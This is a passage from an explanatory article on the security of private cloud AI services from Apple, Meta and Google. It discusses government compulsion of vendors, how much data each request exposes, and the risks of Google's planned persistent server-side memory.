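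Requiring several companies to cooperate protects users less if one government can give orders to all of them. Apple, Google, Meta, AMD, Intel, NVIDIA, Cloudflare and Fastly are all American. Intel and Google may do their engineering independently, but a US court order to both would be a shared failure like the one in the calculation above. Including a vendor from another country would make it harder for one government to compel every company, though the vendor's own government might then make demands.

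A government interested in one person might target the phone instead of the servers. The phone has the unencrypted text, and Apple, Meta and Google each write the software that encrypts it.

### When the service remembers

The percentages above count requests, but some requests contain more information than others. Meta's servers keep no conversation history, so the phone sends the earlier messages again with each new one. A bad server can therefore read much of a long chat even if it receives only the latest request.

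Google plans to store information for longer. Google said in its 2025 brief that attackers couldn't access past data because Private AI Compute discards a user's data when the session ends. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (23 September 2026) introduced a persistent memory layer for the service. Pogorelec (2026) writes in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* that the aim is to let an assistant remember things as a person moves between devices.

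The amount of data one failure could expose will depend on which servers can decrypt the stored memories. In the worst arrangement, which Apple's launch post describes as traditional in cloud services, every application server has credentials for the entire database. An attacker who takes over one server can then read any user's data, even if that person isn't using the service.

A safer design would require the user's device to supply a key at the start of each session. An attacker could then reach only the memories of people whose sessions ran on the compromised server. But if the server loaded a person's whole memory each time, a single session could expose months of information. With 1,000 servers and sessions spread evenly, someone who started 100 sessions while one server was compromised would have about a 10% chance of having it all exposed.
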